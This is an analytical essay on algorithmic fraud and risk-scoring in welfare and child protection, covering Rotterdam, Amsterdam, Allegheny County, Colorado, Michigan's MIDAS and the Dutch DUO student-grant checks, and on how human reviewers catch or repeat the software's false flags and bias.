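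Suppose 20 percent of men and 20 percent of women on welfare are breaking a rule. Investigators check every man in one neighbourhood but check only the women named in tips, half of which are correct. The files will show that 20 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women broke the rule, and a model trained on them will give women higher risk scores. Dividing by the number of checks doesn't correct this, because the women who were checked are not typical of women on welfare.

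Statistical corrections for this distortion have strict requirements. The methods in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give an exact answer if two conditions hold. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those staff check must be no more likely to be breaking the rule than those they don't. Everyone must also have some chance of being checked. Tips break the first condition, since an informant may know something that isn't in the data. The second fails if a filter never sends low-scoring people for checks.

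Rotterdam retrained its model every year on new data that included people the model itself had selected, so its earlier selections could affect later ones. The journalists tested only the version from 2020 and 2021, so their results do not show whether the bias grew over time.

Rotterdam's evaluation found that the model was only 50 percent better at finding fraud than random selection. If random checks find fraud or mistakes in 21 percent of cases, this suggests that the model's hit rate was a little over 30 percent and that about two in three flagged people had done nothing wrong. Officials could make this comparison only because the city had also investigated some people at random. The training data alone would have suggested that half of all claimants were breaking the rules.

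### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer model

Amsterdam took much more care over Smart Check, a model that selected new welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 pieces of information, none of which directly recorded sex or ethnic background. An enforcement employee then checked the result, according to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register.

The training data again came from past investigations. More than half of these cases had the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. The model therefore predicted which applications investigators would find suspicious, which is not quite the same as predicting which ones were wrong.

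The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, and the city compared the model's false flags with those of caseworkers. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to receive a false flag from the model than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers wrongly selected women more often than men, but seemed to wrongly select non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

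Developers then adjusted the weight of each training case based on the applicant's nationality until most of this gap disappeared. Lighthouse Reports says the city used the new version on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, but the register entry gives April to July.

In live use the bias reversed, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. The model was meant to reduce investigations but increased them, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than before. The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the project.

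Selective checking probably explains part of this failure. A model trained on files in which half the cases are suspicious tends to give ordinary applicants scores that are too high, and Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was probably too low for real applications. Raising it would have reduced false flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed.

The city also couldn't tell from the live pilot whether applicants would have been better off under the old process, because the model had completely replaced it. It might have found out by adapting a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for bail decisions, which D'Amour explains.

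Suppose Amsterdam had randomly assigned half the applications to the model and half to the caseworkers, and investigated every flag in the same way. On average, both groups would contain the same number of bad applications. If investigators found 70 among those the model flagged and 50 among those the caseworkers flagged, the model must have missed about 20 fewer, even though nobody knows the total. Investigators would also see how many false flags each side produced. The city could therefore have compared both missed cases and false flags without investigating anyone extra.

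This method cannot estimate the total number of bad applications that either side missed. It also cannot give an exact result for a model that nobody has used on live cases, because that model would select some people whose true status nobody knows.

### Reviewers' decisions as training data

When a reviewer upholds a flag, the case may be recorded as confirmed fraud. If developers use those records to train the next version of the filter, they also pass on the reviewer's mistakes. In the earlier example, 1,980 of the 2,780 flagged people were innocent, so reviewers' mistakes could add many false fraud cases to the training data.

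| Reviewers | Cases recorded as fraud | Innocent people among them | Recorded hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 800 | 0 | 29% |
| As in the earlier example | 1,116 | 396 | 40% |
| Uphold every flag | 2,780 | 1,980 | 100% |

The recorded hit rate rises as the reviewers get worse. If reviewers always defer to the filter, the recorded rate is 100 percent, so managers have little reason to look for a problem, and a new reviewer may conclude that overruling the filter is unwise. The next version of the filter, if trained on the bottom row, would treat the characteristics of 1,980 innocent people as signs of fraud.

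Hiding the score from reviewers, as DWP does with requests for benefit advances, reduces this risk, but less so if they see only the evidence the filter used. The way an agency records its results can also create a false pattern. In Britain's housing benefit reviews, a claim that ended because the claimant didn't reply could count as a success. A model trained on those reviews might learn to flag people who tend to miss letters.

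Similar loops existed long before machine learning. In *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, Zajko (2023) argues that close surveillance of poor and marginalised people has often produced information that officials then used to justify more surveillance. In the Netherlands, officials chose to aim SyRI, an earlier fraud-detection system, at low-income neighbourhoods, and a more accurate algorithm would not have corrected that choice.

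### Checking people without a flag

The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of people whom the filter did not flag. This gives the agency an estimate of how many cases it misses and a fair baseline for its hit rate. It also adds ordinary people to the training data, so that groups the filter rarely flags are still represented.

An organisation can also make the filter itself partly random. Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. In simulations, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, found that a model updated only on such claims may never learn the true pattern, because its new data keep coming from the same kind of case. They propose a lottery in which a claim's chance of investigation is proportional to its predicted probability of fraud, so low-scoring claims are sometimes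 investigated too. In the simulations, the model did learn the true pattern under this lottery. The insurer catches less fraud in the short term, however, because it investigates some claims that are probably honest.

The burden of random checks on innocent people depends on how rare rule-breaking is. In the worked example, 97,220 people have no flag and only 200 of them are breaking the rule. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about two rule-breakers and 998 innocent people. The sample has roughly a one-in-eight chance of containing no rule-breakers, in which case the filter would appear to miss nobody.

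Cronin and Vickers warn about this. In their cancer example, five of the 40 patients with normal scans who had a biopsy turned out to have cancer, and the corrected detection rate was 57 percent. If only one had turned out to have cancer, the corrected rate would have been 87 percent.

A sample of 10,000 would be more reliable. It would usually contain 12 to 29 rule-breakers, so the agency could estimate that it was missing about 115 to 280 people. But staff would have to check nearly 10,000 more innocent people, about five times as many as the filter had flagged.

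Random checks need a much smaller sample when the problem is common. If 21 percent of people are breaking a rule, as in Rotterdam, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate between 17 and 25 percent.

Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the results of a random sample. If they wrongly upheld cases against 1 percent of the innocent people in the sample of 1,000, they would record about ten false cases alongside the two real ones. The agency would greatly overestimate the number of rule-breakers it was missing, and might loosen its filter and flag even more innocent people. It would also have acted against about ten innocent people whom it checked only because they were in the sample.

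The results of random checks also go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, considers banks that want to approve or block some payments without human review. Deng proves that a bank can't use past audits to guarantee today's error rate unless it assumes a limit on how quickly fraud changes. In simulations with three sets of financial data, too few random audits delayed the evidence a bank needed to automate safely, while too many added to the work that automation was supposed to save.

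Staff must also check the random sample in the same way as flagged cases. If investigators visit flagged people at home but only skim the files of people in the sample, they will probably find more wrongdoing among flagged people simply because they looked harder. Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients with positive and negative test results get different follow-up tests. According to Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias*, studies that confirmed results with two or more different tests reported accuracy figures (measured as odds ratios) 60 percent higher on average than studies that used a single test.

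The agency therefore can't make random checks much gentler than the checks it wants to evaluate. But it can keep paying people while it checks them and promise not to act on what it finds, as Amsterdam did when its experts re-examined old applications.

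## How often reviewers clear people who were wrongly flagged

The worked example assumed that reviewers uphold 20 percent of false flags. Real figures are scarce because counting reviewers' mistakes requires knowing which flags were false. Some researchers have built tests from cases whose answers they already knew, and others have studied a computer fault that gave families the wrong score. The state of Michigan rechecked more than 60,000 of its own fraud findings. The results vary widely, and the differences offer some evidence of what a reviewer needs to clear an innocent person.

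### Lookalike faces

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and flags the pair as a match if the score is above a threshold. A false match, in which the photographs show two different people, is a false flag. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the software wrongly matches one in every 1,000 pairs of different people.

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how well untrained people catch false matches. They ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people and sorted the false matches into three bands. Pairs in the loosest band would pass a threshold set at 1 in 1,000 but fail one set at 1 in 10,000. The middle band ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the strictest from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. They left out twins and took some of the highest-scoring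 pairs from each band, so the test used the most deceptive mistakes.

Each of the 801 volunteers judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain the people were different to absolutely certain they were the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different". The volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided.

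| Band | False matches accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| Middle | about 10% | 1.70 |
| Strictest | 21% | 1.24 |

At the strictest level, untrained people still caught about 79 percent of mistakes, down from about 91 percent. The paper's discussion incorrectly states that detection rates "dropped by more than half" at this level. It was the error rate that more than doubled.

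The last column shows how well the volunteers could tell true matches from false ones. Each pair gives a reviewer some impression of similarity. Impressions from true matches form one bell curve and those from false matches form another, and d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the peaks, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of zero is guessing. The formula is

d′ = *z*(true matches accepted) − *z*(false matches accepted)

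where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. The volunteers recognised 67 percent of the true matches, which gives a *z* of 0.44. Accepting 8.5 percent of the false ones gives −1.37, and the difference is 1.81.

The 67 percent matters because a reviewer could clear every innocent person by rejecting every match. These volunteers rejected a third of the true matches, though the researchers had deliberately chosen true pairs with low scores. The volunteers were about eight times as likely to accept a true match as a false one in the loosest band, but only about three times as likely in the strictest. A volunteer's acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that a match was correct by the same factors.

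The volunteers also leaned towards answering "different", perhaps because nine of their 12 pairs did show different people. A reviewer who was just as good at telling faces apart but readier to answer "same" would clear far fewer wrongly matched people. At a d′ of 1.24, a reviewer who recognised 90 percent of true matches would also accept about half of the false ones.

Strict thresholds protect many more innocent people than they harm, even though reviewers uphold a larger share of the false matches that remain. Suppose a system makes a million comparisons between different people. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, it produces about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers like these volunteers would uphold nearly 90 of them. At 1 in 100,000, it produces about 10, and they would uphold about two.

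The people in those last 10 pairs, however, are less likely to be cleared than most of the original 1,000. A stricter threshold removes the faces that look only a little alike and leaves the close lookalikes, who are more than twice as likely to fool the reviewer. An organisation could truthfully report that its false flags had become very rare, even though the remaining ones were harder to clear.

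Volunteers' mistakes also varied by algorithm. In the strictest band, they accepted about 17 percent of the false matches from two algorithms and about 29 percent from another, although all four were similarly accurate by the usual measures. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms rely on much the same features as people do, so both make the same mistakes. That is plausible, but each algorithm contributed only three false matches to each band, so one pair of unusually close lookalikes could account for much of the gap.

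Real reviewers will often have a harder job than the volunteers, who compared photographs that were sharp, well lit and taken from the front. A search through a database of millions would also find closer lookalikes than a search through 2,100 people. Trained examiners would probably do better than the volunteers, though. The biggest difference is that real reviewers usually know the software has declared a match, because that is why they were given the case.

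### When reviewers know the verdict

Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong alert despite evidence against it. Commission errors are the ones that harm people who were wrongly flagged.

Most of the evidence on this question in Green's survey of oversight policies is discouraging. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. In other experiments, people relied on bad algorithmic advice and discounted good advice, so they were usually wrong when they departed from a recommendation.

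Training people and explicitly telling them to check the software reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explaining the software's advice can make people trust it more when it is wrong, even if the explanation has nothing to do with how the algorithm works. In one experiment that Green cites, showing people the inner workings of a model made them less able to spot its mistakes.

He argues that the job itself is difficult. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to recognise when it is wrong, which can be harder than making the original prediction. The argument is weaker when the reviewer can get information the software did not have, because the reviewer then does not have to be the better forecaster.

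Reviewers don't always defer to the software, and they can leave a person worse off when they overrule it. In several American jurisdictions, judges have often overruled algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial. Judges have also made harsher decisions about black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

A large European experiment tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating, and found a less obvious problem. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most of the researchers worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service.

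The researchers began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, as a test of work. To test their honesty with money, each received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and could return as much of it as they liked. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

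The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair adviser and a third had the generic one. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well in the test. The researchers warned those with the generic adviser that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

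The professionals did not follow their AI advisers closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair adviser than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as *algorithm aversion* (an unwillingness to use good advice from a machine) rather than automation bias.

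The advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women. With the fair adviser this preference disappeared, and with the generic adviser it turned into discrimination against women. The generic adviser also shifted choices away from Italians. The professionals often ignored the AI system but still reproduced its bias, so a high rate of disagreement is poor evidence that reviewers are protecting anyone. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

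This result may not apply directly to people who are flagged. The professionals were choosing between applicants, not deciding whether an accusation was true, and their pay gave them no reason to avoid discrimination. They saw only the six characteristics available to the generic adviser, including age, education and an interview score, and could not call a reference or ask an applicant anything. They therefore had little except their own preferences to use in correcting the adviser.

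### Wrong scores at child-protection hotlines

Child-protection workers in the United States have much more to go on. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, staff must decide, often quickly, whether to send an investigator (*screen in* the family) or not (*screen out* the report). An investigation can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong, but a child may be seriously hurt if staff wrongly screen out a report.

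In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave its hotline workers a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. It uses official records to predict whether the county will later place a child outside the home or receive another report about the child. Some very high scores carried the label "mandatory screen-in", although workers could still screen out the report if a supervisor agreed. Unlike the filters described so far, the tool did not hide anyone from the staff, who also considered reports with low scores.

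The county later discovered a software fault that had made some database searches wrongly return zeros, so workers had seen scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. The fault let them test for automation bias without deliberately showing staff false scores, which would have been unethical.

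The workers clearly used the tool. Before it was introduced, they screened in 58 percent of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they screened in 71 percent. But they did not follow it blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and only about 30 percent of the others. They must have noticed signs of danger in the call or the records that the displayed score did not reflect.

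Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they treated families with overstated scores much like families who had correctly received the same scores. In the top band, they made some correction, screening in 57 percent of reports labelled mandatory only because of the fault, compared with 66 percent of all reports labelled mandatory.

That 57 percent is not an error rate, because the wrong scores were often close to the right ones, workers screened in about 45 percent of reports overall, and some families with overstated scores will have needed a visit. A score also counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated, whether or not it was wrong about the child. Still, workers noticed when scores understated the danger more reliably than when scores overstated it, which is unfavorable to falsely flagged families.

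De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several explanations for the workers' success. The workers could listen to the call and look up the original records, including entries the software had wrongly counted as zero. They had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed. The tool gave them a score without reasons, which may have encouraged them to keep reading the records.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

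The same tool gave higher scores to black children on average. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined whether workers passed this difference on to families. The county then told the researchers that it used different data and exclusions for its own analysis. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives corrected figures for reports on which workers had a choice.

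| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The workers prevented most of the tool's racial gap from affecting families. Most were trying to understand each family's situation rather than to reduce the gap, according to a blog post of the same name by GroupLens (2022), a research group at the University of Minnesota. They did not automatically count an entry in a parent's record against the family. One worker considered a prison sentence from ten years earlier irrelevant to what was happening now.

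The workers' achievement looks more modest beside the top row of the table. The gap was almost the same before the tool arrived, so they had mostly prevented a new harm. The middle row is also hypothetical, since the county never let the tool decide alone. It assumes that every child with a high score is investigated, which would have meant investigating 58 percent of children. A stricter cut-off would have produced a smaller gap. For example, only the top scores carried the mandatory label, which applied to 32.5 percent of black children and 20.8 percent of white children.

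A narrower gap does not prove that workers cleared the right families. The original analysis found that the tool alone was 51.0 percent accurate, compared with 46.5 percent for workers using it. With the corrected data, the tool was 48.4 percent accurate and the workers 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues sensibly do not conclude that either was more accurate. They also warn that decisions about a family affect the outcomes researchers use to measure accuracy, which is a version of the selective labels problem.

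Rittenhouse, in an article accepted in 2026, is more positive about the tool itself, finding that its introduction reduced the gap between black and white children in both screening decisions and removals from home, apparently while improving welfare in both groups. The gap in the raw screening rates in the table also narrowed, but by less than one percentage point.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

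Researchers could not assign the tool at random in any of the Allegheny studies. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) did so in a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Staff could see a risk score for some households but not others, and each household stayed in its group if someone reported it again.

Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to discuss new reports. They read out the allegation, looked up the family's history and criminal records, and talked until they all agreed. They sent an investigator in about 30 percent of cases. When they screened out a report, the family often never learned that anyone had reported them, so a correct decision at this stage could spare an innocent family completely.

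The tool predicted whether the county would place a child in foster care within two years. Its score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not include the new allegation. The workers knew this, and their training included the example of a child whose long history produced a high score but whose new report did not legally amount to abuse or neglect, so staff should not investigate the family.

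Teams with access to the score did not investigate more families, but children in their group later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, a fall from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. That result alone could be chance (*p* = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Together, these results are reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that children were safer.

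The teams also seem to have become better at choosing whom to leave alone, which matters more to families under suspicion. Children whom the teams screened out had a lower harm index later if the team had seen the score, although this result was also close to the borderline of statistical significance. Investigators found existing injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6 percent without it. Because the number of visits was the same, fewer went to children who had not been hurt.

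The teams achieved this without simply following the score, since children with high scores were about as likely to be investigated as before. The meeting notes suggest that the tool changed what teams discussed, as those with access more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether something was new or had happened before. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of summarizing a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

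The tool may also have corrected a bias in the workers. Teams without it were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores, while teams with it investigated both groups at comparable rates. This large difference is uncertain because the trial included only 170 black children and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

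People made every decision in this trial, with or without a score, so it does not directly measure how often reviewers clear someone who was wrongly flagged. Grimon and Mills estimated how the tool would have performed alone and concluded that workers using it were probably more effective and fairer than the tool by itself. They could not test this because letting the tool decide alone for one group would have been illegal and impractical.

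### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan provides a rare comparison between cases that software decided alone and cases that also went to a person. Its unemployment system, MIDAS, decided many fraud accusations automatically and referred others to an investigator. After the scandal over MIDAS, the state reviewed both kinds of cases.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports the final results for 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

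| How the agency decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93 percent comes from an earlier review, which covered only some of the cases and was reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 85 percent figure is the better estimate for decisions made by computer alone. The state reversed about 44,000 findings in total. The people affected waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

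The table would be strong evidence for human review if the two groups of accusations had been equally likely to be correct at the start. The odds that an accusation would survive were 15 to 85 when a computer alone made the finding and 56 to 44 when the case went to an investigator, about seven times better. An investigator who was seven times as likely to uphold a correct flag as a false one would produce that difference.

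But the groups probably differed, because the agency did not refer cases at random. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) notes that the referred cases also involved contact with the claimant. Many people never saw the automatic questionnaires. If those who did reply had their cases sent to an investigator more often, part of the difference comes from hearing the claimant's side, regardless of who made the decision. The system may also have referred stronger or more complicated cases.

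The table also leaves out anyone an investigator cleared, because it contains only findings of fraud, so the 44 percent can't be read as the share of false flags that investigators upheld. Investigators might have cleared nine out of ten innocent people and still produced this figure, if most of the people referred to them were innocent. The table does show that a Michigan resident who lost a case after a person had looked at it still had a good chance of having been wrongly accused.

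The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 14,454 fraud cases with staff involvement. The agency had reversed 47.5 percent of them. In 72 percent of those reversals, the original fraud finding depended on averaging a person's wages over three months.

Averaging a quarter's wages over its 13 weeks works badly for anyone who has just lost a job. Someone might earn $6,000 in the first six weeks, become unemployed, and correctly claim benefits for the other seven. The average comes to about $460 a week, so the person appears to have worked throughout while claiming to be unemployed. An investigator who relied on that average would be using the same false evidence the computer used. Asking the employer for the wages week by week would have exposed the mistake.

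Another 15 percent of the reversals came after the agency managed to reach the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 percent, the file already contained useful information that had arrived after the original decision.

A reversal did not always mean that the person had done nothing wrong. Across the whole review, the agency reported that most of the people it cleared of fraud had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. They were still wrongly flagged for fraud, which requires intent and carried heavy penalties. In the averaged-wage cases, the agency reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of those people may have been cleared only because nobody could prove the case against them.

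### Why some reviewers catch mistakes

These studies disagree partly because they asked people different kinds of questions. Automation bias appears mostly in research on tasks such as flying an aircraft or diagnosing a patient, which have a correct answer that someone could in principle find. Algorithm aversion, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, appears mostly in research on forecasting what people will do. A flag for a past offence raises the first kind of question and a flag for future risk raises the second, so reviewers may trust a face match too much and a risk score too little.

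Access to independent information seems to explain more of the difference in how often reviewers clear people who were wrongly flagged. The hotline workers heard an allegation that the tool had not used, while many of Michigan's investigators relied on the same averaged wages as the computer. The face-matching volunteers had no extra facts, but people compare faces somewhat differently from an algorithm and can notice a scar or a mole that the algorithm does not use. The volunteers' advantage shrank as the faces became more alike.

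Reviewers can still make bad decisions when they have extra information. Green cites experiments in which a risk score made judges and law students give more weight to risk and less to other factors, apparently without realising it. The Colorado teams avoided this problem, perhaps because they read the allegation aloud before anyone looked up the score. Other research supports that order, finding that people tend to use algorithmic advice better if they have to make a preliminary decision before they see it.

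Time probably matters too. Complicated tasks and time pressure both make people rely more on software. In Colorado, almost all of the benefit came from difficult reports, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. This doesn't prove that longer discussions cause better decisions, because teams spent longer on harder cases. But a reviewer with two minutes per file could not work as these teams did.

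The effect of training is harder to judge. Telling reviewers to be careful has not worked well, but years of doing the job without the software seem to have helped reviewers in Allegheny County. That advantage may not last, because staff who join after a tool arrives never get the same practice, and existing staff can lose skills they no longer use. Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals complained that at work they rarely learned how their decisions had turned out, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI system.

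Finally, reviewers may have personal reasons to uphold a flag. A caseworker who clears a family can be blamed if the child is later hurt, but seldom suffers for ordering an unnecessary investigation, even though it harms the family.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged person is guilty, *G* the cost to the reviewer of clearing a guilty person, and *I* the cost to the reviewer of upholding a flag on an innocent one. A reviewer who wants to avoid trouble will uphold the flag whenever

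*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *I*

If a reviewer considers clearing a guilty person and upholding a flag against an innocent person equally bad, they uphold a flag only when guilt is more likely than innocence. If they consider clearing a guilty person nine times as bad, they uphold it whenever the chance of guilt is above 10 percent.

In the earlier worked example, 29 percent of flagged people were breaking the rule. Without new information, a reviewer who considered both kinds of error equally bad would clear everyone. A reviewer who considered wrongly clearing someone nine times as bad as wrongly upholding a flag would uphold every flag, although 71 percent were false. To persuade the second reviewer, an innocent person would need evidence at least 3.6 times as likely to come from someone innocent as from someone guilty. A payslip could easily meet that standard, but a sincere denial might not.

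None of these studies measured how much reviewers feared the consequences of clearing someone, so the size of this effect is unknown. Such fear would be consistent with the behaviour of the judges who overruled recommendations to release defendants, and of the hotline workers who corrected low scores more readily than high ones. Organisations can also make it harder to clear someone. In Allegheny County, workers who disagreed with the highest scores had to persuade a supervisor, but they could proceed without doing so if they agreed.

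Limited capacity can instead give reviewers a reason to clear people, separate from any sympathy for them. The Colorado teams could not investigate everyone, so an unnecessary visit to one family used up time that another child might have needed. Reviewers lack this reason when upholding more flags doesn't use up their organisation's resources.

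## Benefit investigations and what they put flagged people through

A reviewer who wants more information than the filter used has to collect it, and in benefit cases it tends to come from the flagged person's bank statements, home, relatives and neighbours. Collecting it is intrusive even when the result is in the person's favour, so the check burdens people in addition to exposing them to the risk of a wrong decision.

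In its checks on Dutch student grants, DUO gave more than 350,000 students a risk score between 2012 and 2023, according to Holstege and colleagues. Erasmus Magazine reported that by mid-2023 investigators had made close to 25,000 home visits and found abuse almost 10,000 times. By then DUO had reclaimed 13.2 million euros in grants and issued 7.4 million euros in fines. In 2024 the government announced a 61 million euro compensation plan, about three times the total of those grants and fines.

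### How staff chose whom to visit

DUO kept no record of students' origins, so for years nobody could measure whom the checks affected most. In 2024 the national statistics office supplied grouped figures on where students and their parents were born. DUO had hired Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, to analyse them. Its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) follows everyone who held the larger grant in February 2014 through each stage of the checks. "Non-European descent" here means that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

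| Stage in 2014 | Students | Of non-European descent |
|---|---|---|
| Received the larger grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Visited at home | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, nothing wrong found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, judged to be abusing the grant | 1,240 | 86.3% |
| Objected to DUO's decision | 1,290 | 85.2% |

(The last row counts everyone who objected during 2014, including students who first claimed the grant after February, so it is slightly larger than the row above it.)

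The score accounts for the rise from 22 to 36 percent. It did not use origin, but two of its three factors, type of education and distance from parents, were closely related to origin. Students of non-European descent made up 63.3 percent of students in the lowest levels of vocational education, which added most to the score, compared with 13.2 percent at university. They made up at least 42 percent of students living within a kilometre of their parents, but only 11 percent of those living more than 50 kilometres away. The third factor, age, partly offset the other two, because younger students scored higher and students of non-European descent were older on average. Overall, students of non-European descent were twice as likely as students of Dutch descent to receive a high-risk score.

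The Dutch privacy regulator found that DUO had chosen these characteristics on the basis of "experience and common sense", according to DataGuidance's summary of the investigation. Later research found a consistent link between distance from the parents and abuse of the grant. The link with type of education was not strong enough, and the government conceded in an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, that type of education had not been a justified criterion.

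Caseworkers then went through the list for each region in order of score and picked 2,400 of the 42,800 high-risk students to investigate. Controllers never visited the other 94 percent. Many of these students probably avoided a visit only because DUO had no capacity to visit them, though the caseworkers' review may have protected some from a crude filter.

Staff picked about 11.5 percent of the high-risk students of non-European descent for a visit, compared with about 2 percent of those of Dutch descent. Among students with a low-risk score, those of non-European descent were still 1.8 times as likely to be picked. Across all scores, they were 6.2 times as likely.

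Algorithm Audit's counts allow a rough estimate of how much of that ratio came from the software. If staff had picked students at the same rate regardless of origin within each of the high-risk, low-risk and unknown groups, students of non-European descent would have been about 1.7 times as likely as everyone else to be picked. Working strictly from the top of the list would have raised this figure somewhat, but not nearly enough to match the actual ratio. Even in the highest risk category, 43.5 percent of students were of non-European descent, compared with 73.9 percent of the high-risk students whom staff picked.

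The pattern was similar in 2019. By then most recipients were vocational students, because the government had abolished the grant for new students in higher education in 2015. Students of non-European descent were slightly less likely to get a high-risk score than those of Dutch descent (0.9 times as likely). This was partly because the rule could not score people whose parents' address was unknown, a group that included many refugees and other immigrants. Staff nevertheless picked students of non-European descent 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch descent.

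Manual selection therefore added to the bias of the score, and was probably the larger source of bias. The consultancy PwC had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier investigation for the education ministry, finding that civil servants had contributed to the discrimination by how they chose which students to examine more closely (DutchNews.nl, 2024). The education minister told the Tweede Kamer that he recognised this conclusion and regretted it.

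Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It did not investigate how the gap arose, but it suggests that the work instructions may have been responsible. The instructions exempted students who lived alone, as a couple, in student housing or in a care institution. The reasons to visit included living with a relative, living far from the place of study, and living in a home with many residents for its size.

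Each of these has some connection with false addresses. But NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* reports that students with a migration background were less likely to live in student housing. The exemption therefore helped them less. Others moved in with family for reasons unrelated to the grant. Zahra, the student who moved in with her elder brother, had wanted to rent a room, but her Afghan mother worried that this would hurt her reputation. A caseworker could produce most of the disparity by following the instructions, without thinking about anyone's origin.

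The statistics office's figures showed that DUO treated people differently by cultural background. DUO had told Erasmus Magazine in 2023 that it could not be doing this because it did not record cultural background, but the missing records had only prevented it from seeing the difference. Amnesty International lists warnings from DUO's own employees and from lawyers that the agency did not investigate properly.

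The opposite happened in Allegheny County, where child-protection hotline workers kept most of a tool's racial gap from affecting families. Those workers had an allegation to consider. DUO's caseworkers had none, and most of what they added to the score was the same kind of information, about the sort of household a student lived in, so their review repeated the profiling instead of testing it.

### What controllers found at the door

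More than half of the visits in 2014 (1,570 of 2,810) turned up nothing wrong. Students of non-European descent were three times as likely as those of Dutch descent to have such a visit.

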